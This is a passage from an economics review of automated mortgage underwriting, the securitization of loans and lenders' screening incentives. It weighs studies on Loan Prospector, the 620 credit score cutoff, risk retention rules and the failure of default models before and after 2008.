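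This is strong evidence that statistical rules were better than Freddie Mac's reviewers at weighing the facts in a loan file. It is much weaker evidence about soft information. The reviewers judged files after the loans had closed, unlike a loan officer, who can question an applicant or call an employer. The lender's own staff had also approved every loan in the sample, so the test leaves out the applicants they turned away. And by 2000 Freddie Mac had several more years of repayment records, perhaps including records of these loans, which makes the 1995 version the fairer test. Trials that give real loan officers a credit score test more directly how the score affects their own checking.

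Freddie Mac used Loan Prospector's better predictions to accept many more borrowers, when it could have kept the volume of lending steady and reduced its losses. The loans that the 1995 version accepted included about 9 percent of all the seriously late loans in the sample, while those that the 2000 version accepted included about 61 percent. In *Automated Underwriting*, also a Freddie Mac study, Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) used older and newer versions of Loan Prospector to score everyone who applied through it in 2002. The 1995 version would have accepted 51.7 percent of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version 83.4 percent.

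Gates and colleagues rightly present this as wider access to homeownership. The loans that the 2000 version accepted also had a lower delinquency rate than the much smaller group that the human underwriters accepted. But these borrowers were repaying in fairly good economic years. In 2000, the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac warned that automated underwriting was untested in a severe national downturn, according to *Subprime Markets, the Role of GSEs, and Risk-Based Pricing*, a 2002 report by Temkin, Johnson and Levy for the US housing department.

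### How the new rules affected loans and house prices

Lenders adopted the programs slowly. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either one. Use jumped during a refinancing boom in 1998 and leveled off at just over 60 percent in 2001. Simply comparing lenders with and without the software would be misleading, because lenders that buy new technology early may also be more ambitious in other ways.

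Johnson and Tzur-Ilan avoid much of this problem by comparing early adopters with each other. They identify nine lenders that were using Loan Prospector when it became publicly available in 1995 and 17 that were using Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at the same time, but only the Loan Prospector group got new lending rules. Lenders seem to have chosen the program made by the company that already bought most of their loans, so the choice probably had little to do with plans to lend more freely.

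Johnson and Tzur-Ilan then look at about 675,000 home purchase loans made between 1992 and 1996. They compare loans with the same year, ZIP code, borrower income quartile and type of buyer, treating loans the lender kept as a separate group. After adoption, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points more at the Loan Prospector lenders, an increase of roughly 10 percent relative to the average share of 22 percent. The average loan grew by about 5 percent of the borrower's income. A household earning $50,000 would have borrowed about $2,500 more, on top of a typical loan of $100,000.

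The new rules should have had little effect on loans that also had to meet someone else's standards, such as loans sold to Fannie Mae or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find almost no change in those loans. If the Loan Prospector lenders had become more aggressive, or demand had risen among their customers, these loans would probably have grown too.

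House prices also rose. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measure each ZIP code's exposure by the share of its 1993 loans that came from the Loan Prospector group. Where this share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, prices rose an extra 1.8 percent over the next three years. Prices had not been rising faster in the more exposed ZIP codes before then. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find no significant effect when they repeat the calculation for similar lenders that had not adopted either program early.

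Processing became only a little faster. Lenders with early access to Loan Prospector closed purchase loans 3.6 days sooner than similar lenders without it, and turned applicants down 11.3 days sooner. Desktop Underwriter sped up lending by a broadly similar amount, but its early use had no significant effect on house prices. This is good evidence that the new rules, rather than automation alone, raised prices.

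The comparison covers only 26 lenders, so one or two unusual firms could affect the results considerably, though the results hold when Johnson and Tzur-Ilan predict each lender's choice of program from its earlier sales. More importantly, they do not measure defaults, so their results show that people borrowed more but not that lenders misjudged who could repay.

### The dispute over the housing boom

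Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also estimate that the same effect would have raised house prices nationally by 16 percent between 1993 and 2005, as other lenders adopted the new rules. They warn that this estimate rests on strong assumptions. One is that lenders across the country could all get the extra money to make larger loans. Otherwise, interest rates would have risen and held prices back.

Foote and colleagues agree that software loosened the limits on debt, but they think the effect on the housing market was modest. They study how closely the size of a new mortgage follows the borrower's income, using federal lending records and a survey covering about 35,000 recent home buyers. Looser limits should mainly help people with lower incomes, whom the limits had constrained most, and so weaken the link between income and loan size. That link did weaken in the 1990s, and young people with some college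 education, who could expect their incomes to rise, bought homes sooner. In the 2000s, however, loans grew by about the same proportion at every income level. Foote and colleagues conclude that borrowers and lenders acted on a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the new rules increased borrowing at all income levels, so a broad rise in borrowing doesn't rule out a change in lending standards. They also say that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the software at once, and that its gradual spread better fits the path of national house prices.

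The first reply is weaker than it looks, because Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's evidence is too imprecise to show that the effect was even across incomes. They estimate that the increase in high loan-to-income lending was 1.3 percentage points smaller for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers than for the highest, with a standard error of 2.3. The true increase for the lowest-income quarter could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points smaller to 3 points larger than for the highest.

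Still, a comparison of similar ZIP codes is better evidence about prices than a national pattern in loan sizes, and the local effect of 1.8 percent is hard to dismiss. The timing of adoption limits how much of the boom the software can explain. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan assume that adoption stopped growing in 2000 and that each lender's effect on prices took three years to build up. On those assumptions, the software stopped adding to prices by about 2003, before the last and riskiest years of the boom, which optimism explains better. The two explanations are compatible. In a 2018 version of their paper, Foote and colleagues wrote that the technology may have let the boom grow by helping borrowers and lenders act on optimistic beliefs.

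### Shared rules, then and now

When many lenders use one program, a change in its rules reaches all their customers at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan test whether this made house prices in different places move together. They measure the link between two counties by how much of each county's lending came from different lenders that were early users of the same program. After adoption, prices became more correlated between counties with stronger links through Loan Prospector. Links through Desktop Underwriter made no difference at first, but they did when the data were extended to 2003, by which time Fannie Mae had changed its rules.

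The typical effect was small. A one standard deviation increase in the Loan Prospector link raised the correlation between two counties' price growth by about 1 percentage point. But a higher correlation made CDOs backed by loans from many places riskier to hold.

Desktop Underwriter and Loan Product Advisor, Freddie Mac's current system, still dominate automated underwriting of US mortgages. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, analyzed federal records of mortgage decisions from 2019 to 2023 in six large states and found that the two programs handled between 77.7 and 90.0 percent of the automated decisions each year.

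| Year | Desktop Underwriter | Loan Product Advisor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 63.9% | 15.9% | 79.8% |
| 2021 | 64.4% | 25.6% | 90.0% |
| 2023 | 55.8% | 21.9% | 77.7% |

Of the 2,376 lenders that used automated systems, more than half sent over 90 percent of their decisions through a single system. An error in either program could therefore affect many otherwise unconnected lenders. Han points out that the records show shared dependence, not correlated failure.

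### What subprime lenders used

Subprime lenders made little use of either program at first. Temkin and colleagues interviewed people in the industry for their 2002 report, and the subprime lenders they contacted did not use automated underwriting. Some large lenders thought of their business as making "story loans," where the underwriter has to consider facts that no formula covers. Their underwriters could depart from written guidelines without penalty. So the riskiest part of the market relied most on human judgment.

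What these lenders did later is less clear. The Real Deal's *Subprime's own HAL 9000* (2007), a summary of a New York Times story, reports that web-based software was generating as much as 40 percent of subprime loans. Lenders could assess an applicant in seconds instead of collecting paper proof of income. Don't Mess With Taxes' *Subprime lending, brought to you by Texas* (2007), which draws on the same story, says that the large subprime lender First Franklin had one such program, LendTech, by 1999. A former lender writing in HousingWire recalled that most subprime lenders had some automated underwriting by 2004, and that the best systems could grant exceptions to the guidelines.

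Other accounts from the time describe a larger role for people. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) says that human underwriters still typically handled B and C loans, the riskier grades of subprime. In June 2007, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Vendors Offer Products Designed To Improve Subprime Underwriting* (2007) reported that they still handled most subprime mortgages. The accounts may be compatible, because if software produced 40 percent of the loans, people produced the other 60 percent. A lender could also use software for a preliminary answer and a person for the final one, as New Century could with FastQual. But the evidence here consists of press reports and recollections, and it gives only weak support to the popular idea that computers had taken over subprime lending.

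Complaints about the subprime programs often concerned their inputs. Credit Slips points out that a program's recommendation is worthless if the underwriter has typed in false or unverified figures. Nicolas Retsinas, a Harvard professor quoted in *Housing* (Calculated Risk, 2007), thought that lenders had come to value credit scores so highly that they lost sight of whether borrowers actually had the income. This is a particular danger with low-documentation loans, where a program can give an exact weight to an income that nobody has confirmed.

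A lender could also set up its software to sell more expensive loans. ABA Journal's *Subprime Crisis Spotlights #1 Lender* cites a New York Times report that, until 2006, Countrywide had its computers leave out applicants' cash reserves. The omission made applicants look riskier than they were and encouraged staff to offer them costlier loans, which earned the company more. A more accurate model would not have helped, because Countrywide reportedly left the information out on purpose.

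### Worse judgments or looser rules

For loans that went through Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs, the evidence points to looser rules for everyone rather than worse judgments of individual borrowers. The software ranked borrowers better than human reviewers did, and the companies used that advantage to approve more people and larger loans. This was reasonable if the predicted default rates were right. But the looser rules also raised house prices, and rising prices hide weak loans, so the new rules may have looked safer than they were while more lenders kept adopting them.

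Loan officers may still have checked less when an "accept" let a loan skip human review, because an officer who no longer expects to make the decision has less reason to ask about a job or a missed payment. None of these studies measures how much of that checking stopped, or how many defaults it would have prevented.

None of the studies covered here compares similar subprime loans underwritten with and without software. Default models failed badly on these loans, but they did so after lenders had changed their behavior, which could have happened whether a person or a program made the decision. Evidence on high-risk borrowers is still scarce, as Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) point out in their study of the FHA's August 2016 decision to stop requiring human underwriting for some borrowers with low credit scores and heavy debts.

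## Natural experiments on loan sales and screening

Economists have looked for natural experiments, in which a rule or event makes some loans easier to sell than otherwise similar ones for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. If the theory of Rajan and colleagues is right, lenders should screen the easily sold loans less, and more of them should default.

### Borrowers on either side of 620

A borrower with a FICO score of 621 is about as likely to repay as one with a score of 619, but Keys and colleagues argued that investors treated them differently. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised caution with borrowers below 620, and investors in private mortgage securities adopted 620 as a rule of thumb. A lender could then expect to sell a loan at 621 more easily than one at 619, so it had less reason to check the higher-scoring borrower carefully, for example by calling their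 employer.

Defaults normally fall as scores rise. If they jump upward at exactly 620, the score itself can't be the reason. Economists measure such a jump with a method called regression discontinuity. Keys and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to the results below 620 and another to the results above it, using an equation of the form

Y = a + bT + f(s) + T × g(s) + error.

Y is the outcome at each score, such as the number of loans or the share that defaulted, and s is the score minus 620. T is 1 at or above 620 and 0 below it. The functions f and g are smooth and equal zero at s = 0, so b is the size of the jump at 620.

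The data cover more than one million subprime home purchase loans that lenders made between 2001 and 2006 and then securitized. Among low-documentation loans, Keys and colleagues found more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. In the version they published in 2010, the loans just above 620 were also 10 to 25 percent more likely to default within two years. The average default rate was 5 percent, so the difference was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

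We can also use these figures to estimate how risky the borrowers who missed out below 620 were. Suppose 100 borrowers get loans just below the line and 5 default, while just above it 200 get loans and 11 to 12.5 default. If the first 100 would have got loans on either side, the extra 100 account for 6 to 7.5 of the defaults. Stricter screening at 619 would then have excluded a somewhat riskier group, but more than nine in ten of them would not have defaulted within two years.

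Keys and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Interest rates, loan sizes relative to house values, and local incomes were nearly the same on both sides of the line, so borrowers above it did not look riskier by these measures. In a December 2008 draft, they also report a similar gap among independent mortgage companies. These companies had no deposits and little capital with which to hold loans, so lenders keeping their best loans and selling the rest is unlikely to explain the gap.

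For loans with full documentation, the market used a lower cutoff of 600. The number of securitized loans roughly doubled at that cutoff too, but the default rate did not change significantly. Keys and colleagues took this as a sign that easier sales weaken screening mainly where the lender has to rely on soft information.

They also used two state laws against abusive lending. Georgia's took effect in October 2002 and made the buyers of a loan liable for some of the lender's violations. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools that contained Georgia loans, until the state amended the law in early 2003. New Jersey passed a similar law and amended it in 2004. The jump in the number of securitized loans at a credit score of 620 almost disappeared while the laws were in force and returned soon after they were amended. This suggested that the jump depended on investors' willingness to buy.

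The design measures a difference at one credit score, so it can't show how much screening would have been best or how much of the crisis came from too little screening. Keys and colleagues also did not determine whether investors knew about the extra defaults and paid accordingly. They were puzzled that borrowers on both sides of that score paid similar interest rates.

### A cutoff for lenders

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (first circulated in 2009, revised in 2011), Bubb and Kaufman agree that lenders screened borrowers differently on either side of 620. They think lenders did so because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to.

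In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders for a "basic" review of borrowers with credit scores above 660, a "comprehensive" review of those between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed" review of those below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar instructions in 1997. Both companies would still buy loans to borrowers below 620 if the lender had good reasons for approving them. Their contracts required lenders to follow the guidance, and they could stop doing business with a lender that ignored it.

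The two companies also built the cutoffs into Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector. An application with a credit score of 620 was more likely than a similar one at 619 to get an "accept" and skip human review. If it didn't, the lender might ask about cash reserves, unusual income or a recent missed payment, or meet the applicant in person. Lenders used these programs for loans they kept or sold to private investors, as well as for those they sold to Fannie and Freddie.

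The software is a less convincing explanation for subprime loans, since subprime lenders were slow to adopt it. But a lender could apply the cutoff without it. Keys and colleagues quote the website of one subprime lender, Advantage Mortgage, which required a second review of every loan below 620. They offer this as evidence that lenders took more care where loans were harder to sell, but it fits Bubb and Kaufman's account at least as well.

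Bubb and Kaufman use a simple model to explain why a sharp cutoff could make sense even for a lender that never sells a loan. Investigating an applicant costs c for each dollar of the loan, and exposes a future defaulter with probability s. A defaulter repays nothing. If x is the share of applicants at a given score who would repay, an investigation saves (1 − x)s on average, so the lender investigates only when

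(1 − x)s > c, which is the same as x < 1 − c/s.

There is also a lower score below which the lender refuses everyone.

Suppose c is 0.01 and s is 0.5. The lender stops investigating applicants once 98 percent of them are good. Just below that cutoff, it catches half of the 2 percent who would default, so about 1 percent of its loans go bad. Just above the cutoff, it doesn't investigate, so 2 percent go bad. The default rate doubles at the cutoff even though the lender bears every loss itself.

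The model predicts the number of loans much less accurately. In this example, the lender turns away only the 1 percent of applicants it catches, so lending rises by about 1 percent at the cutoff. Keys and colleagues found that lending more than doubled there. Something else must have kept many good borrowers below 620 from getting loans. Lenders may have refused anyone who raised a doubt, or applicants may have given up during a longer review.

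### Whether lenders sold a larger share above the line

Keys and colleagues' main data contained only securitized loans, so they could not calculate what share of all loans lenders sold. Suppose 1,000 people apply with a credit score of 619 and another 1,000 with a score of 620. The lender approves 200 of the first group and 400 of the second, and sells 90 percent of the loans in each. The number of securitized loans doubles from 180 to 360. But the lender is no more likely to sell a loan at 620 than at 619, so it has the same incentive to screen both groups.

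Bubb and Kaufman used records that covered more than half of outstanding US mortgages and included loans that lenders had kept. They separated conforming loans, which are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, from jumbo loans, which are too large. Almost all the jumbo loans that lenders sold went to private investors. The table shows how the results changed at each cutoff, in percentage points, for loans made between 2003 and 2007. A loan counts as a default if the borrower fell at least 61 days behind within three years.

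| Loans | Cutoff | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Conforming | 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Jumbo | 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jumbo | 660 | +3.2 | No significant change |

The jumbo results matter most here because the original theory was about private investors. Defaults on jumbo loans jumped by nearly the same amount at credit scores of 620 and 660, although lenders sold a slightly larger share only at 620.

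The cutoffs also persisted when issues of private mortgage securities fell to about $60 billion a year in 2008 and 2009. The number of loans still jumped at a credit score of 620, and the jump was largest in 2009 and 2010. It appeared even among loans backed by the FHA and the Veterans Administration, nearly all of which lenders securitize regardless of the borrower's score.

Bubb and Kaufman then repeated the original test using only loans that lenders had kept. The number of these loans rose by about 40 percent at a credit score of 620, and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By the original study's reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders screen less carefully.

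Bubb and Kaufman also reexamined the state laws. If easier sales caused the extra defaults, there should have been more defaults above 620 than below it before and after the laws were in force, and no gap while they were in force. Keys and colleagues had instead found no gap before and after, and fewer defaults above 620 during the laws. The laws also restricted risky lending directly. For example, Georgia allowed certain high-cost loans only if the lender reasonably believed that the borrower could make the payments. Bubb and Kaufman compared the two states with their neighbors and found no fall in the share of loans that lenders sold.

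### The reply, and what remains of the 620 evidence

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) responded in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* with data on prime and subprime loans, including loans that banks had kept. They found that both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them affected screening in the subprime market for low-documentation loans. Time matters because the lender bears the loss if a borrower stops paying before the sale. Lenders also changed their decisions in ways they did not report to investors, as expected if they were saving effort that buyers could not see.

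In an earlier draft of their response to Bubb and Kaufman, Keys and colleagues argued that the two had mixed separate markets. The concern is reasonable, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought about three-quarters of the conforming loans that lenders sold, so a jump in private sales could disappear in an average across both markets. Keys and colleagues later suggested that Fannie and Freddie's stricter monitoring of lenders had helped protect screening in their part of the market.

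Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answered that draft in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*. They found that 18 percent of their conforming loans had been held at different times by both Fannie or Freddie and a private securitization, so the two markets overlapped. The jumbo loans avoid this problem. Time to sale did not explain the defaults either. It hardly changed at 620 for conforming loans. Lenders sold jumbo loans about 0.7 months sooner above 620, but fewer than 1 percent of loans near 620 defaulted in a period of that length, compared with about 31 percent over three years.

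They also questioned whether such small changes in sales could have such large effects. Using data from a single lender, Keys and colleagues had estimated that the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from a base of over 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12 percent. Because the lender kept fewer than 10 percent of its loans, that increase in sales cut the share it kept by more than a sixth. Still, it is hard to believe that this alone would nearly double the default rate.

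Restricting the comparison to low-documentation loans causes another problem. Asking for documents is part of screening, and Bubb and Kaufman show that the share of low-documentation loans jumps at 620. The low-documentation group above 620 therefore includes borrowers who would have had to prove their income if they had scored a point lower. This group may differ from the low-documentation group below 620 even if lenders treated the two identically in every other way.

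Bubb and Kaufman's explanation is more convincing. The 620 cutoff is good evidence that lenders checked some borrowers less and that those borrowers defaulted more often. But it only weakly supports the claim that loan sales were the reason, because lenders were separately told to relax their checks at the same score. The contrast between loans with and without full documentation still suggests that screening matters more where hard information is scarce, although the two groups also had different cutoffs.

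*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) uses similar variation in how easily lenders could sell loans. It reports that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, and that the problem was smaller where brokers had a financial stake in the loans. If the variation comes from the cutoff, the same objection applies, because the cutoff may show which lenders relaxed screening the most without showing that loan sales caused this.

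In *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), the published version of their paper, Bubb and Kaufman say their findings should make people less inclined to believe that securitization led to lax screening. That is reasonable for people who held this belief because of the 620 result. But the test can't isolate the effect of loan sales, so it gives little reason to think the effect is zero.

If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the jump in defaults at the cutoff is better evidence about software and human review than about loan sales. Defaults on conforming loans rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from about 23 percent, an increase of roughly a seventh. Some of that increase probably occurred because an "accept" let lenders skip a closer look. This need not conflict with the Freddie Mac study in which human underwriters did worse than Loan Prospector, because a lender reviewing an applicant below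 620 could collect new information. Comparing loans on either side of the cutoff can't separate the effects of the software, the written guidelines and looser demands for documents.

### Banks caught with unsold loans

The market for private mortgage securities froze in the middle of 2007, when many banks still held loans they had meant to sell. Selling a loan could take two to three quarters, so a bank that had made poor loans to sell could be left holding them. Purnanandam (2011), in *Originate-to-distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, uses the freeze to compare banks that mostly made loans to sell with banks that mostly made loans to keep.

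Purnanandam measures each bank's involvement in loan sales by dividing the mortgages it made for resale in a quarter by the mortgages it already owned. In late 2006, the average was just under 30 percent. The study follows the banks from the third quarter of 2006 to the first quarter of 2008 and compares the most involved third with the least involved third.

At first, the two groups wrote off similar shares of their mortgages. By the end, write-offs had risen fivefold at the banks that had sold the most and two- to threefold at the others, according to the 2010 version of the paper. Purnanandam also finds larger losses at banks that had been unable to sell their loans. The difference remains after matching banks by size, cost of funds, house location and borrowers' recorded characteristics.

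One test comes closer to measuring screening by comparing the interest rates a bank charges borrowers who look alike on paper. A bank that investigates these borrowers will charge them different rates because it knows more about them. The banks most involved in selling loans charged more uniform rates. This fits weaker screening, but loan buyers could also have given the banks standard price lists. In that case, a bank might still have screened applicants and used what it learned to reject some of them rather than to adjust their rates.

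This design improves on the 620 cutoff because it includes loans that banks meant to sell but couldn't, and it doesn't depend on what lenders did at a particular score. But banks chose how much to sell, and those that chose to sell a lot may have had looser standards anyway. Federal loan records in those years did not include credit scores, so matching on those records leaves out an important measure of risk. A bank with many unsold loans also owned more new mortgages, and recent buyers are the most likely to owe more than their house is worth when prices fall. Such a bank's losses could therefore have grown faster even if it had screened as carefully as others.

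The effect was stronger at banks with less capital. Purnanandam argues that if banks had sold loans only because they were short of capital, thinly capitalized banks should have done no worse than the others. Their heavier losses instead fit the theory that such banks take more risk because their owners have less to lose.

Choi and Kim (2020), in *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, study the same collapse but measure how long lenders took to process each application. After 2007, lenders could still sell conforming loans easily, but larger loans had become much harder to sell. Lenders then spent significantly more time on applications for larger loans than on applications for conforming loans. The gap widened more at banks that had relied heavily on selling loans.

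This is more direct evidence about effort than default rates are, because it doesn't depend on what later happened to the borrowers. But a longer wait doesn't always mean a closer check, and lenders may also have worried more about large loans as house prices fell. The gap also widened more at banks with less capital, which fits the argument of Fishman and colleagues that banks investigate more when each loan uses up scarce capital. And even if lenders became more careful when sales stopped in a crisis, they may not have become equally careless when sales were growing.

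### Making sponsors keep some of the risk

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, requires the firm that organizes a securitization (the sponsor) to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. The rule lets researchers study the opposite change, in which sponsors that had been able to pass on nearly all the risk had to keep some of it.

The effect of a 5 percent stake depends on which 5 percent the sponsor keeps. If a pool of loans worth 100 loses 2, a sponsor that owns 5 percent of every tranche loses 0.1, but one that owns the bottom tranche of 5 loses the full 2. In the earlier example, the lender had to keep more than 30 percent of its loans before screening all its applicants was worthwhile. A 5 percent share of every loan would have been far too little, but a bottom tranche of the same size could have been enough.

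*The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2020) uses difference-in-differences to study loans on commercial property, such as offices and shopping centers. It compares the change in loans covered by the risk retention rule with the change over the same period in loans the rule did not cover. In a 2018 version, Furfine found that the covered loans had markedly higher interest rates and were smaller relative to the value of the property. In the published version, they were also less likely to run into trouble than other loans with the same recorded characteristics.

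Only this last result bears on screening. If loans that look the same on paper perform better once the sponsor has to keep some risk, somebody may be checking things that don't appear on paper. But the study doesn't measure the checking, and sponsors might instead have chosen property types or cities they trusted more. Sponsors also seem to have rushed deals through in the months before the rule took effect. If they rushed the loans they least wanted a share in, the loans made before the rule were worse than usual, which makes the improvement afterward look larger than it was.

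The rule did roughly triple how much risk sponsors kept. Other studies also find effects. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024) reports fewer expected defaults, a longer wait before securitization and slower growth in lending. Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, find significant changes in underwriting in a sample of 63,153 commercial loans securitized between 2010 and 2019.

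Borrowers paid for some of this safety through higher rates and smaller loans, so the rule could make lending safer without making everyone better off. The results may also apply less well to home loans before 2008. A sponsor of commercial mortgages can examine each building and its tenants, because the loans are large and relatively few. For home loans, Goldman Sachs would have had to get New Century's staff to take more care over thousands of households.

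## Loan records, failed default models and misreporting

Loan records cover the whole boom, so researchers can use them to check whether lending changed across the market as loan sales grew. But house prices and low-documentation lending were also rising in those years, so the records don't separate causes as cleanly as natural experiments, which compare loans at a particular cutoff or moment.

### Interest rates and credit scores

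Rajan and colleagues tested their theory, in which lenders that expect to sell their loans stop collecting soft information, on securitized subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, the share of subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. For each year, they fitted the equation

r = a + b × FICO + c × LTV + error.

In the January 2009 draft, the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the house's value) together explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Two borrowers with the same score and the same percentage down payment could pay very different rates in 1997, but their rates were usually much closer by 2006.

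Rates converged most among the borrowers whom lenders had most reason to investigate. For scores below 600, the standard deviation of rates at a given score averaged 2.2 percentage points and shrank by about 0.15 points a year, compared with about 0.05 points a year for higher scores. Cheaper funding doesn't explain this well. If it had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, they would presumably have charged those borrowers more, which would have spread the rates out.

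The loose link between scores and rates in 1997 doesn't prove that lenders were using soft information well. They might have set rates haphazardly, or charged more to people who didn't shop around. In their 2015 article, Rajan and colleagues report that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization grew. This helps answer the objection, because haphazard early rates would have had little predictive power to lose.

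A bigger weakness is that the data did not show how much of its lending each lender sold. Rajan and colleagues therefore compared years instead of lenders, so anything else that changed steadily between 1997 and 2006 could have contributed to the trend.

### A default model that stopped working

Rajan and colleagues then built a default model like those used by investors and rating agencies. They fitted it to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35 percent of subprime loans on average. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and loan type to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. It treated loans with full documentation separately from loans with low documentation.

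The model predicted too few defaults in every later year. Among loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6 percent would default, but 13.9 percent did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and small down payments.

Falling house prices can't explain the error for 2004, because the national price index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007. They matter more for later loans. To allow for them, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years as an input. The table shows the gap between actual and predicted default rates, in percentage points.

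| Loans made in | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted model that knows later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices account for about 40 percent of the refitted model's error for 2005 loans and 60 percent for 2006 loans. Weaker screening could explain at most roughly the rest, because statewide price averages miss local crashes, and the data used to fit the model included few large price falls, and so little evidence of how borrowers react to them.

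Two further tests point more specifically to screening. From 2003 on, the errors were substantially larger for low-documentation loans than for full-documentation loans. A lender that skips soft information has less other information to use when a loan has little documentation. Both kinds of loans went largely to the same places, and about 82 percent of the ZIP codes with the most lending of one kind were also among those with the most lending of the other. Rajan and colleagues also used only earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders were still selling relatively few loans. The average error was close to zero.

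The comparison by documentation assumes that the economy affected both groups of borrowers equally. That is doubtful, because people with irregular earnings often chose low-documentation loans and may lose more income in a downturn. But a downturn is a poor explanation for the gap among loans made in 2003 and 2004.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship can break down when a change in policy or incentives leads people to behave differently. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to default models because their data include only loans that a lender chose to make.

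Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score and down payment, and 100 of them would default. A careful lender calls their employers, identifies 60 of the 100 who would default, and lends to everyone else. Of its 940 loans, 40 default, so a model fitted to its records predicts a default rate of about 4.3 percent for borrowers like these. If the lender stops calling employers, it makes all 1,000 loans and 10 percent default, even though the applicants, their scores and the model haven't changed.

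More data from the careful years would only make the 4.3 percent estimate more precise. Correcting it requires data from after the change, but a two-year default rate takes two years to observe, and lenders may have changed their behavior again by then. Rajan and colleagues recommend assessing risk more conservatively in the meantime.

Using a model can also change lenders' behavior in ways that make the model fail. When buyers price loans on a few recorded facts, a lender gains by finding borrowers who look good on those facts but are weak in other ways. Bank regulation can create a similar incentive. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, the capital a bank had to hold depended partly on default models, so a bank could hold less by choosing loans that were riskier than the model predicted. If many banks use the same few models, they may all choose such loans at the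 same time.

### The same failure with few private loan sales

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, found that default models did not work better after 2008, when private securitization almost disappeared. The models should have improved if private loan sales were the main reason they failed. The study used millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. For each year, Kiefer and Mayock fitted a model to that year's loans and used it to predict defaults in all the other years.

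The predictions could be badly wrong even one year ahead. A model fitted to loans from 2006 predicted 37 percent too few defaults on home purchase loans from 2007, and 52 percent too few on refinancing loans. But a model fitted to purchase loans from 2007, the worst year, predicted 363 percent too many defaults for 2015.

Kiefer and Mayock also ran the models using the actual changes in local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates over the next two years. The errors for 2007 shrank to 12 percent for purchase loans and 32 percent for refinancing loans. But large errors remained after the crisis. Even with the actual changes, a model fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42 percent too many defaults on purchase loans made in 2015.

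Kiefer and Mayock tried a random forest, a more flexible machine learning method that combines the results of many simple decision rules. Its predictions were typically worse than the standard model's, so the standard model probably did not fail just because its equation was too simple. Fitting the models to loans from a mix of good and bad years made the standard model more stable but barely helped the random forest.

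Kiefer and Mayock think the models failed because the link between a borrower's recorded characteristics and later misfortunes keeps changing. For example, borrowers with small down payments might be unusually likely to lose their jobs in one recession but not in the next. A model fitted to the first recession would then overstate the risk of a small down payment in the second.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a failed model as proof that loan sales weakened screening. It is less of a problem for the Lucas critique, because lenders also changed their behavior after 2008. They became much stricter, so a model fitted to loans from lax years should predict too many defaults. Lenders also did not go back to keeping most of their loans. In the first nine months of 2019, they kept 37 percent of new first mortgages, and most of the rest went to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or securities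 backed by Ginnie Mae.

The remaining evidence against loan sales is the pattern of the default models' errors before 2007, especially the difference between low- and full-documentation loans. That pattern suggests that loan sales may have weakened screening, but the size of the errors is weak evidence of this, because models often make errors that large for other reasons.

### Loans that one bank sold or kept

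At one large bank, the mortgages it sold did better than the ones it kept, although one might expect the reverse if lenders took less care over loans they meant to sell. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Securitization and Loan Performance*, studied all 721,767 mortgages that the bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008, 89 percent of which it sold. By early 2009, 28.2 percent of the sold loans had been at least 60 days late at some point, compared with 32.9 percent of the loans the bank had kept.

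| How the bank got the loan | Documentation | Sold loans that became delinquent | Kept loans that became delinquent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Full | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Directly | Low | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Through a broker | Full | 23.2% | 27.2% |
| Through a broker | Low | 31.7% | 39.0% |

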